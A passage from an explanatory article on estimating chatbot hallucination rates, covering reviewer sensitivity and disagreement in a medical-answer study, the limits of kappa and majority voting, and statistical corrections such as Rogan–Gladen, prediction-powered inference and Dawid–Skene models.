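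Ratings of whole answers also missed errors. Reviewers rated each answer's overall accuracy before going through its passages, and these ratings had a correlation of only −0.39 with the share of passages containing an error. Most top-rated answers with three or more passages contained at least one error.

### Limits of the one-fifth figure

First-pass reviewers may have missed more errors than the table suggests, because adjudicators saw only passages that a reviewer or the judge had flagged. A passage still counts as sound if they all missed its error. This selection also favours the original judge, because adjudicators checked its flags but not those of other judges. In nine new runs, GPT-5 had a median precision of 82% and a median sensitivity of 67% against the medical experts' labels. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the same prompt, reached 83% and 59%. Some apparent false alarms in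 these runs may be real errors that nobody has adjudicated.

The design could also make the first-pass reviewers look worse than they were, because their comments may have swayed the adjudicators. On first reading, medical experts found an error in 65% of their judgements. That rose by 20 percentage points after they read the comments, which they were told to assume were correct. Nearly a quarter of the experts' error verdicts therefore depend on comments they had not independently checked.

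Sometimes the judge's comment was right. One chatbot listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. A medical expert saw nothing wrong until reading the judge's comment that ulcerative colitis, which affects only the colon, does not usually cause greasy stools. The expert then admitted missing the error and called it major. A persuasive but mistaken comment could also have changed the expert's verdict.

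The adjudicators also used a broader definition of error. First-pass reviewers were not told to check references and had no passage-level label for missing information, but the medical experts' instructions gave incorrect or non-existent publications as examples of minor errors. Of the 692 passages in which medical experts confirmed an error, 21% had a comment about citations and 22% had one about missing information. First-pass reviewers therefore missed some errors that they had not been asked to find. This doesn't explain all the misses, because in 35% of their initial judgements the medical experts found a major error, one that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

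### Disagreement among the adjudicators

Most passages had one adjudicator of each kind, but some had two. Two medical experts judged 114 passages. They agreed that 90 contained an error and that two did not, and they split on 22. They agreed on 81% of passages, but Krippendorff's alpha is only 0.05. Two fact-checkers judged 203 passages. They agreed that 118 contained an error and that 19 did not, and they split on 66. They agreed on 67% of passages, and alpha works out at about 0.15.

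The verdict "no error" was especially hard to reproduce. Of the 24 cases where at least one medical expert found no error in a passage, both experts found none in only two. These figures come from disputed passages, so adjudicators would probably agree more often on a random sample.

Medical experts and fact-checkers agreed 73% of the time, with a score of 0.18 on a version of kappa that compares two groups. The automated judge agreed more with the fact-checkers, with a score of 0.40, perhaps because its verdicts resemble those from a check against published sources. Medical experts also draw on their clinical experience.

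Reviewers sometimes disagree about what a lack of evidence means. A chatbot told a user that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. The medical expert found no error, but the fact-checker found no evidence for the claim and labelled it a fabrication. Measures of source support and factual correctness differ over unverifiable claims in the same way, and training either reviewer better would not necessarily resolve the disagreement.

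Reviewers can also give a passage the same label while disagreeing about what is wrong with it. In an answer about a 14-year-old with cystic fibrosis, a chatbot wrote that patients typically need 200% to 300% of the standard calories. The fact-checker cited a hospital document that recommends 30% to 50% more than other teenagers need. The medical expert thought that many children do need two to three times the usual intake, but accepted most of the other criticisms of the passage. Both labelled the passage as containing an error, so the study counts them as agreeing.

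These fact-checkers worked as individuals, not for an organisation such as Full Fact, so their weak agreement doesn't show how often professional fact-checking organisations would reach different verdicts on the same claim.

### The recheck of MedExpert

To see whether other datasets had missed errors in the same way, Cecil and Freedman applied their method to MedExpert, a set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Experts had already marked the sentences with factual errors. The GPT-5 judge disagreed with the published labels on 124 passages, and medical experts adjudicated those.

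The judge had flagged 65 passages that MedExpert treated as correct, and the adjudicators confirmed an error in 51 of them, or 78%. One error that could have caused harm was about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test that samples the fluid around the fetus. Others were minor, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during the procedure. In the other 59 passages, MedExpert recorded an error that the judge had not found. The adjudicators confirmed only 32 of those errors, so the published labels probably contain false alarms as well as omissions.

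The recheck can't show how many errors MedExpert missed overall, because it covered only passages where the judge disagreed with the labels. Cecil and Freedman also warn against reading the recheck as an audit. MedExpert's reviewers may have been looking mainly for errors that could harm a patient, while the adjudicators applied a wider definition of error.

### Voting by reviewers who miss most errors

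Evaluators often ask several people to label each claim and take the majority verdict. This reduces false alarms, but if each reviewer misses most errors, it also discards most of the errors they find. Suppose three reviewers each catch 21% of hallucinations, as in the medical study, and that whether one catches a given hallucination doesn't depend on whether the others do. The chances that they flag a hallucination are:

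at least two of three: 3 × 0.21² × 0.79 + 0.21³ ≈ 11%

at least one of three: 1 − 0.79³ ≈ 51%

A majority vote of three reviewers therefore catches about half as many errors as a single reviewer. Adding reviewers lowers detection further, and a majority vote of 11 would catch only about 1.5% of errors. Majority voting improves detection only when each reviewer catches more than half of the errors.

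Accepting a flag from any reviewer finds far more, but every reviewer's false alarms count too. The table below assumes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are hallucinations, and reviewers who each wrongly flag 2% of the sound claims. (The medical study's figures imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 1.5%.)

| Rule | Hallucinations flagged, of 100 | Sound claims flagged, of 900 | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
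| A single reviewer | 21 | 18 | 3.9% |
| All three reviewers | 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| At least two of three | 11 | 1 | 1.2% |
| At least one of three | 51 | 53 | 10.4% |

The last rule comes closest to the true rate of 10%, but only by luck, because its 53 false alarms roughly offset its 49 missed hallucinations. More than half of its flags are wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 claims were hallucinations, the same rule would report 19% instead of the true 30%.

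The last rule works better for collecting candidates that someone then adjudicates, which is how Cecil and Freedman used their reviewers and judge. In the invented example, an adjudicator would check 104 claims instead of 1,000 and could remove the false alarms, but would still miss the 49 hallucinations that nobody flagged.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers miss errors independently. If 21% of the errors were obvious to everyone and the rest were invisible, all four rules would catch 21%. Some errors are easier to see than others, so the majority rule usually catches somewhat more than the formula predicts, and the "at least one" rule somewhat less. In the medical study, pairs of first-pass reviewers both flagged a passage about 1.7% of the time. If a third of the passages contained errors, independent reviewers would have done so about 1.4% of the time, so the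 assumption seems close to correct there.

### Kappa when errors are rare

Kappa and alpha tend to be low when nearly every claim gets the same label, because chance agreement is then high, so low values do not always mean that reviewers are careless.

If two reviewers agree on 94% of 1,000 claims, kappa is 0.88 when each flags half of the claims, but about 0.37 when each flags only 5%. They disagree on 60 claims in both cases, but they share 470 of their 500 flags in the first case and only 20 of their 50 in the second. The lower kappa reflects a real problem for anyone who wants to know which claims are hallucinations, because each reviewer confirms fewer than half of the other's flags.

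However, kappa can also fall when the reviewers are just as good as before. If two reviewers each catch 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 5% of sound claims, independently of each other, their kappa still depends on how common hallucinations are.

| Share of claims that are hallucinations | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.41 |

Raw agreement between reviewers can rise while kappa falls. As models improve and hallucinations become rarer, kappa will tend to fall even if the reviewers stay the same. An evaluator who compared kappa for two sets of reviewers might wrongly conclude that the set with the lower value needed more training.

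This explains part of the low alpha in the medical study. First-pass reviewers agreed on 88% of passages when each passage counts equally, but alpha was 0.15 because they passed nearly everything. The medical experts who adjudicated failed nearly everything, so chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, and they reached 81%. Because so few passages got a pass from either expert, the estimate of their alpha is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.27.

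A kappa is therefore more useful when published with the counts behind it: how many claims both reviewers flagged, how many neither flagged, and how many only one flagged. Readers can then see whether the disagreement concerns the flags, the passes or both.

### Agreement across tasks

Agreement also depends on the task, and can be almost perfect when reviewers compare a short answer with a reference that someone else has already verified. Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *Halluscoring 2026*, describe a competition for systems that detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. One of its two datasets, HalluScore, has 827 questions and answers from 17 models. Two annotators labelled the answers using verified reference answers and supporting evidence, and Cohen's kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each model. On the second dataset, HalluTruthQA, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer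 was a hallucination, but 0.80 for the detailed type of hallucination.

A reference helps most with errors that are easy to overlook. For example, a model was asked what year the Syrian poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and it answered 1945. The year is right, but according to the reference answer, he graduated from the University of Damascus. The model's answer accepts the question's false premise, and the dataset labels it a hallucination. A reviewer who looked up only the year would probably have marked the answer correct.

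HalluScore also avoids the problem of rare errors because it keeps questions that consistently triggered hallucinations. The high kappa shows that the two annotators applied the references in the same way, but not that the references are right. It also doesn't cover the experts' work to verify them.

Long documents make the task much harder. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers to questions about supplied documents. The documents average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Annotators labelled each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (making no factual claim about the question). On cases with three independent votes, Fleiss' kappa for agreement between annotators was 0.46.

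Applying the rules requires close reading. In one example from the guidelines, a sentence in an answer calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar. The article reports what Docter said about a new film but does not give his job title, so the correct label is "not mentioned". An annotator could easily accept the sentence because the rest of it matches the article.

Chen and colleagues also selected difficult cases for TRIVIA+. To increase the share of hallucinations, they kept questions on which the largest model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer. The share ended up at 35%, so hallucinations were too common for rarity to explain much of the low kappa. Chen and colleagues suggest that the length of the documents explains it, which is plausible, but they don't report agreement separately for short and long documents.

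After two rounds of training, individual annotators were about 77% accurate. When two of them agreed, their shared label was right 89% of the time. If they had made mistakes independently, that figure would have been about 92% with two possible labels, and probably higher with four. The annotators apparently tended to make the same mistakes, and voting can't remove mistakes they share.

Chen and colleagues tried to limit this by adding votes where they were most needed. In the first round, two people labelled each sample. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. For the remaining two-thirds of the data, Chen and colleagues used a Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's error rate from the pattern of agreement, to identify several weak annotators. They removed these annotators and collected three votes per sample. Voting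 suits these annotators better than the medical reviewers, since each is right far more often than not, although overall accuracy of 77% doesn't show what share of the hallucinations each one catches.

| Labelling task | Evidence available to reviewers | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluScore, Arabic questions | Verified reference answer | Cohen's kappa | 0.94–0.98 |
| HalluTruthQA, Arabic questions | Verified reference answer | Cohen's kappa | 0.92 |
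| TRIVIA+, questions about documents | Document, often long | Fleiss' kappa | 0.46 |
| Medical answers, first pass | Own knowledge or a web search | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 |
| Disputed medical passages, fact-checkers | Sources they found, earlier comments | Krippendorff's alpha | about 0.15 |
| Disputed medical passages, medical experts | Own knowledge, earlier comments | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 |

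The statistics differ slightly in how they calculate chance agreement, and the mix of labels differs much more, so the exact differences between the rows mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom rows is too wide for the choice of statistic to explain. Reviewers agree much more when someone has already established the answer than when they have to find and weigh the evidence themselves. A high kappa from a test with reference answers is therefore no evidence that reviewers would agree on chatbots' open-ended answers.

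### Rewriting an answer instead of marking it

Reviewers may find more errors if they have to correct them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, using 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which up to six annotators had highlighted the hallucinated words in each answer. When annotators only highlight errors, one may mark a noun and another the whole sentence, and a quick reader can pass over small mistakes without considering what the correct text would be.

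Liu and colleagues recruited 40 people to correct the answers while changing as little as possible. Each person revised 15 answers, which took about an hour. Four people revised each answer, two with Google and two with GPT-4o, which also listed its sources. A word processor recorded their edits, and deleted text counted as hallucinated. The next table compares the average number of tokens that each method identified.

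| Share of annotators who had to agree | Marking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting identifies more hallucinations and makes annotators more consistent. The result is encouraging, but the number of tokens changed is not the number of errors. In one example, a model claimed that David Sandberg's first film as director was *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* and added that it had won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The reviser substituted the correct film, *Lights Out*, and deleted the sentence about the prize, which was true of *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* but didn't belong in the corrected answer. Someone marking errors might have highlighted only the title and the year.

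The two groups also used different sources: the original annotators used Wikipedia, while the new ones had Google or GPT-4o. Unanimity is easier to reach among four people than among six, which favours rewriting in the last row. The choice between Google and GPT-4o made no significant difference, but participants' backgrounds did. Those from outside computer science and related fields deleted about 4,070 tokens each, compared with about 3,250 for those within them. Most of the participants from outside these fields came from the humanities, and many of the questions were about history or art.

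Agreement on individual tokens was 76% for rewriting and 46% for marking. These are raw percentages, so they are not comparable with the kappas above. The 46% figure is surprisingly low, because people who marked tokens at random, all at the same rate, would agree on at least half of them on average. Some annotators may have marked far more tokens than others, or the calculation may have left out tokens that nobody marked.

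Nobody checked whether the deletions were correct, so it is unclear how many of the extra deleted tokens belonged to real errors. If a third party checked a sample of the passages that only one method identified, it would show whether rewriting helps people find more real errors or only leads them to delete more.

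## The case for correcting the rate for labelling errors

First-pass reviewers who catch only a fifth of the errors, as in the medical study, can still provide useful evidence if someone has measured how often they go wrong. A screening test misses some infected people and flags some healthy ones, but epidemiologists have long used these two error rates to estimate how many people are infected from the share who test positive. Some evaluators want to use the same method to estimate the true hallucination rate from verdicts on AI answers.

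Supporters of correction argue that an evaluator who publishes the raw share of flagged claims is also assuming, implausibly, that the reviewers make no mistakes or that their mistakes cancel out.

### Solving for the true rate

The relation between the labelled rate and the true rate from the first section can also take this form:

labelled rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

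The first term is the share of claims that reviewers would flag if there were no hallucinations at all. Subtracting it from both sides and dividing gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed for screening tests in 1978:

estimated true rate = (labelled rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the share of hallucinations that reviewers flag minus the share of sound claims they flag. It is 1 for perfect reviewers and 0 for reviewers who flag claims at random. The judge in the first section had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, so its J is 0.6, and the estimator corrects the judge's labelled rate of 11.2% to the true rate of 2%.

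Suppose reviewers flag 5% of a model's claims and have a sensitivity of 0.21, the figure for the medical study's first-pass reviewers. The corrected hallucination rate then depends heavily on their specificity.

| Specificity | Calculation | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.05 ÷ 0.21 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 0.04 ÷ 0.20 | 20% |
| 0.96 | 0.01 ÷ 0.17 | 6% |
| 0.95 | 0 ÷ 0.16 | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.95, false alarms would account for every flag, and at any lower specificity the corrected estimate would be negative. Telling these cases apart takes a large calibration set. If reviewers wrongly flagged two of 200 sound claims, the best estimate of their specificity is 0.99, but the 95% interval for their false-alarm rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Even if the sensitivity is exactly right, the true hallucination rate could then be anywhere from about 8% to 23%, which is a wide range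 but still excludes the raw figure of 5%.

### Why false alarms matter most when hallucinations are rare

A judge that misses a tenth of hallucinations lowers the labelled rate by a tenth of the true rate, whatever that rate is. But when the true rate is low, false alarms can outnumber real hallucinations, as in the first section's example. The next table shows this happening even with a good judge, one with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

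| True rate | From real hallucinations | From false alarms | Labelled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.0% | 0.8% | 18.8% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.95% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.99% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

If a developer cut the true hallucination rate from 1% to 0.1%, the rate measured with this judge would fall from 1.9% to 1.1%, so a tenfold reduction would look like a drop of less than half.

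*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of posts to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. If 0.1% of views go to such content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. The Pinterest team therefore writes its labelling prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, subject to a minimum sensitivity. It publishes the uncorrected rate as long as false alarms are negligible and, as a rule of thumb, applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches a tenth of the labelled rate. For reviewers who flag 5% of claims, the threshold would be a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

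Trusted verdicts on sound claims are therefore especially valuable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an approximate formula for dividing a fixed number of trusted verdicts between sound claims and hallucinations. For a judge that flags 10% of claims, misses 10% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 2.5% of sound claims, the formula gives about 4.5 sound claims for every hallucination. A random sample would contain more than ten, so the best calibration set for this method oversamples hallucinations.

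### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another correction, prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. It adjusts a large cheap sample by its average error on a small trusted one. The evaluator runs the judge on a large sample of claims and on a random calibration set, then subtracts the judge's average error in the calibration set from its flagged share in the large sample:

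estimated rate = flagged share of large sample − (flagged share of calibration set − trusted rate in calibration set)

Suppose a judge flags 11% of 10,000 claims. In a calibration set of 500 more claims from the same model, it flags 60 (12%), while trusted reviewers find 50 hallucinations (10%). The judge's rate is two percentage points too high on the calibration set, so the corrected estimate of the hallucination rate is 11% − 2% = 9%. The evaluator doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

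A refinement called PPI++ lets the evaluator choose how much to rely on the judge:

estimated rate = trusted rate in calibration set + λ × (flagged share of large sample − flagged share of calibration set)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's flags. The evaluator picks the λ that gives the smallest variance. This λ is larger when the judge's flags match the trusted verdicts more closely.

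To compare the methods on this example, assume that the judge caught 40 of the 50 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 20 of the 450 sound claims. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive variance formulas for the three corrections, which give these results:

| Method (invented data) | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 trusted verdicts alone | 10.0% | ± 2.6 points |
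| Rogan–Gladen | 8.7% | ± 2.8 points |
| PPI | 9.0% | ± 2.2 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.61) | 9.4% | ± 1.9 points |

The Rogan–Gladen interval is slightly wider than the one from the trusted verdicts alone, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts has not made the estimate more precise. Rogan–Gladen uses the calibration set only to measure the judge's errors. PPI++ also uses the set's hallucination rate, which was one in ten. Without the judge, an evaluator would need about 930 trusted verdicts to get an interval as narrow as the one from PPI++.

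### Latent-class models

Rogan–Gladen and PPI both need trusted verdicts. Latent-class models, such as the 1979 Dawid–Skene model used in the TRIVIA+ study, work without them.

For example, two reviewers who never raise false alarms might each flag 50 of 1,000 claims, with ten claims flagged by both. The second reviewer found ten of the first reviewer's 50 hallucinations, or 20%. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding the rest, their 50 flags are 20% of the total, so there are about 250 hallucinations. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

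If reviewers sometimes flag correct claims, two reviewers are not enough to estimate the true rate. There are five unknowns (the true rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity), but the counts of claims flagged by both reviewers, by neither, by only the first and by only the second provide three independent figures. Three reviewers provide seven figures for seven unknowns, which is just enough.

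The Dawid–Skene method starts with a guess about which claims are hallucinations, often the majority vote. It then repeats two steps until the numbers stop changing:

- Estimate each reviewer's error rates as if the current guess were right.
- Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is a hallucination, so that reliable reviewers count for more.

The average of the final probabilities is the estimated hallucination rate.

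The counts that Cecil and Freedman published for their medical answers allow a rough test of the idea. With each passage weighted equally, the average first-pass reviewer flagged about 7.9% of passages, and a pair of reviewers both flagged the same passage about 1.7% of the time. Assuming no false alarms, the two-reviewer calculation gives 0.079² ÷ 0.017, or about 37%. With a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it gives about 28%. The second estimate is close to the adjudicated shares of 28% and 32%, although the 1.5% itself comes from the adjudicated verdicts.

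But the calculation assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently, meaning that once we know whether a claim is a hallucination, one reviewer's verdict doesn't help predict another's. If the two reviewers above had both flagged the same 40 claims because the errors in them were obvious, the estimate would fall from 250 hallucinations to 63.

In the worst case, three reviewers all catch the same 21 obvious hallucinations out of 100 and miss the other 79. Since they agree on every claim, a latent-class model would treat all three as perfect and estimate 21 hallucinations. Adding reviewers with the same blind spot would only make that estimate look more reliable. The TRIVIA+ annotators apparently shared some mistakes, and automated judges might share more, especially if they have similar training data or the same prompt. For example, three judges that all reject true claims that aren't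 in the source would produce a consistent estimate of source support when the evaluator wanted factual correctness.

Supporters can reply that trusted verdicts on even a small random sample would reveal a large shared blind spot. Collecting such a sample is sensible, but an evaluator who has one could also use PPI++, which does not require the judge's mistakes to follow any particular pattern.

### How wide the corrected intervals are

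Chen and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also showed that a well-tuned PPI++ reaches the smallest variance possible from these data. Their proofs assume a calibration set drawn at random from the same claims.

They then simulated evaluations of 2,000 items, with trusted verdicts on about 20, 100 or 200 of them. PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. When the judge was right 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++'s.

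Their test on real data used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and a random tenth of the votes served as the calibration set. The intervals below are averages over 1,000 random splits.

| Method | Width of 90% interval |
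|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ and two equivalent methods | 27 to 30 points |

An interval 76 points wide barely narrows down a percentage. The raw share was still worse, because its intervals never contained the true value in three of the six combinations of judge and opponent.

Even PPI++ gave slightly wider intervals than the human votes alone would have given. Each calibration set had only about 41 to 49 human votes, which by the usual formula would give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide. In theory, PPI++ can't do worse than the trusted verdicts alone in large samples, but with fewer than 50 of them the evaluator has to estimate λ from very little data. These judges were also weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

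*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reached a similar conclusion about the Rogan–Gladen correction. It compared seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes. For every judge, the corrected estimate had a higher variance than one made by using the same number of human labels to score the answers directly, though the difference was small for Claude Opus 4.6. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough for the corrected estimate to have the lower variance.

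When hallucination rates are low, it is harder for a corrected estimate to match the precision of direct human labelling. The paper derives the break-even condition for a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of answer and can label an unlimited number of them. A judge that is right 90% of the time gives a more precise estimate than direct human labelling only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At 95% accuracy, the range widens to between 6% and 94%. So if a model hallucinates in 5% of its claims, Rogan–Gladen with a 95%-accurate judge is still less precise than estimating the rate directly from the same number of trusted verdicts on a random sample of claims.

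### Calibration sets with too many hallucinations

Despite its wide intervals, Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the share of hallucinations in the calibration set differs from the share in the claims under test. Such differences are common because people who build labelled datasets often add hallucinations to have enough to study.

Take the judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and a calibration set in which half of the claims are hallucinations. The judge flags 40% of that set, which is ten points too low. The model under test hallucinates in 10% of its claims, and the judge flags 16% of them, which is six points too high. PPI adds the ten points from the calibration set to the 16% and arrives at 26%. Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer:

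(0.16 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.60 = 10%

The average labelling error that PPI uses for its correction depends on the mix of hallucinations and sound claims, whereas sensitivity and specificity are each measured within only one of those groups. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* prefers Rogan–Gladen mainly for this reason, and confirms in simulations that PPI becomes biased as the mix in the labelled sample diverges from the mix in the data being evaluated.

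This defence still works only if the judge is equally good at spotting hallucinations in both sets, which is often not the case when one set is deliberately difficult, like FaithBench. An evaluator who used a judge's error rates on FaithBench to correct a rate for ordinary summaries would probably overcorrect for both kinds of mistake, and the estimate could be too high or too low.

The safest remedy is to draw the calibration set at random from the claims under test. Dobi and colleagues do this by sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. They warn that the judge's error rates estimated from a convenience sample can be wrong if widely seen posts are harder to label than others.

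### Judges that treat models differently

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the judge's error rates, which can differ between models if the judge finds one model's mistakes easier to spot than another's. An evaluator who compares several models may still want to measure these rates once and reuse them, because trusted verdicts are expensive and the rates seem to depend only on the judge.

Suppose models A and B both hallucinate in 10% of their claims. The judge catches 80% of the hallucinations from either model, but wrongly flags 2% of A's sound claims and 6% of B's, perhaps because B adds more background. The labelled rates are 9.8% for A and 13.4% for B. If the evaluator measures the judge's error rates on A and uses them to correct both models, A's corrected rate is 10% and B's is 14.6%. The correction widens a false gap from 3.6 points to 4.6.

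*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found a much larger distortion in real data. Its author, James Fiedler, compared the accuracy of two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with known answers. The next table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

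| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but both the raw verdicts and the shared correction put Qwen clearly ahead. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The evaluator divides by J, which magnifies any mismatch in calibration, so a small J turns a moderate error into a huge one.

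Calibrating separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left Rogan–Gladen with an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ did best because λ, the weight it gives the judge's verdicts, shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies more on the trusted verdicts. Its interval for biology still excluded the true difference.

The mathematics results are more worrying in one respect, because a routine check would not have ruled out shared calibration. The judge's J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero. The shared correction still produced a clear lead for Qwen when there was almost none.

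In reply, Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and state whether the models shared a calibration set. He does not suggest going back to raw verdicts, which were wrong in both subjects and with both judges he tested. If J is low or differs between models, he says evaluators should make a weaker claim instead of looking for the estimator with the most attractive result. This is good advice, but measuring J for each model requires trusted verdicts on each model's answers, which removes much of the saving that made shared calibration appealing.

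### Flags that carry almost no information

A correction can't recover information that the flags do not contain. The counts from Valjakka and colleagues for Mistral-7B's answers provide an extreme case. Under the source-support prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged all 153 hallucinated answers and 144 of the 147 sound ones. As a test of factual correctness, it therefore had these error rates:

sensitivity = 153 ÷ 153 = 1.00

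specificity = 3 ÷ 147 ≈ 0.02

J = 1.00 + 0.02 − 1 ≈ 0.02

The Rogan–Gladen estimator returns exactly 51%, the annotator's rate, when applied to the same 300 answers. This match is circular, because the error rates came from those answers. In practice, the estimator would be applied to new answers that nobody has labelled. It would divide by about 0.02, which multiplies any change in the labelled rate by 49. The next table shows what would happen with 300 new answers.

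| Answers flagged, of 300 | Labelled rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 294 | 98.0% | 2% |
| 296 | 98.7% | 35% |
| 297 | 99.0% | 51% |
| 298 | 99.3% | 67% |
| 300 | 100% | 100% |

Each additional flag raises the estimate by 16 points. The specificity is also uncertain, because it depends on only three answers that GPT-5.4 passed. No useful correction is possible here. PPI++ would avoid the large swings, but its interval would be almost the same as the interval from the annotator's labels alone, since GPT-5.4's flags explain only about 1% of the variation in those labels.

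Defenders of correction can fairly say that the method worked, because it revealed a J of 0.02. The judge was assessing source support, so the right response is to change the prompt. An evaluator who published the raw 99% without a calibration set would have had no warning of the problem.

A weak judge that flags nothing is just as uninformative. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human review of them confirmed 23 defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. These defects are a broader category than hallucinations, but the same correction applies. When the labelled rate is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is specificity − 1, which is never above zero, so the corrected rate is zero or negative.

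If the gate flags none of 100 conversations, its long-run flag rate could still be as high as about 3%. If it caught 21% of faulty conversations and raised no false alarms, the true rate of faulty conversations could be as high as 3% ÷ 0.21, or about 14%. If it caught only 2%, the limit would be above 100%, so the result would not rule out any rate. A zero is therefore reassuring only when someone has shown that the judge can find this kind of fault.

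In this case, looking at how the system produced its flags was more useful than any formula, because the explanation was not statistical. The developers had set the gate to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The language model that scored quality recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but its notes did not affect the gate.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate flags 10% of conversations, the true rate is between 29% and 56%, assuming a sensitivity of 18% to 22% and a specificity of 95% to 100%. They describe this as an order-of-magnitude illustration, because nobody had measured the specificity and the sensitivity came from recurring patterns of fault, not from single conversations.

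### When the trusted verdicts are wrong

Every method that uses a calibration set estimates the rate the trusted reviewers would have reported if they had checked every claim. If those reviewers miss half the hallucinations, PPI's estimate will approach half the true rate, and a larger calibration set will only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that human reviewers agree or have a fixed way of resolving their disagreements, and treats the resulting labels as the truth.

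The medical study shows how much can depend on that assumption. The unanimous first-pass labels confirmed only 2% of the GPT-5 judge's flags, so an evaluator who calibrated the judge on those labels would have "corrected" its rate to almost zero.

Better reviewers reduce labelling errors but do not eliminate them. Because their adjudicators often disagreed too, Cecil and Freedman advise treating adjudicated verdicts as another view of the data, not as the final truth. The correction changes noticeably depending on whether medical experts or fact-checkers adjudicate. First-pass reviewers had a sensitivity of 21% and a false-alarm rate of roughly 1.5% when judged against the medical experts' verdicts, compared with 20% and roughly 2.7% against the fact-checkers'. If similar reviewers flagged 5% of another model's passages, the corrected rate would be about 18% using the medical experts' figures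 and 13% using the fact-checkers'.

Supporters of correction can answer that both figures are well above 5% and that an evaluator can publish both. The five-point gap between them comes from the trusted verdicts, so adding more cheap labels would not close it.

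## The case for reporting disagreement instead of resolving it

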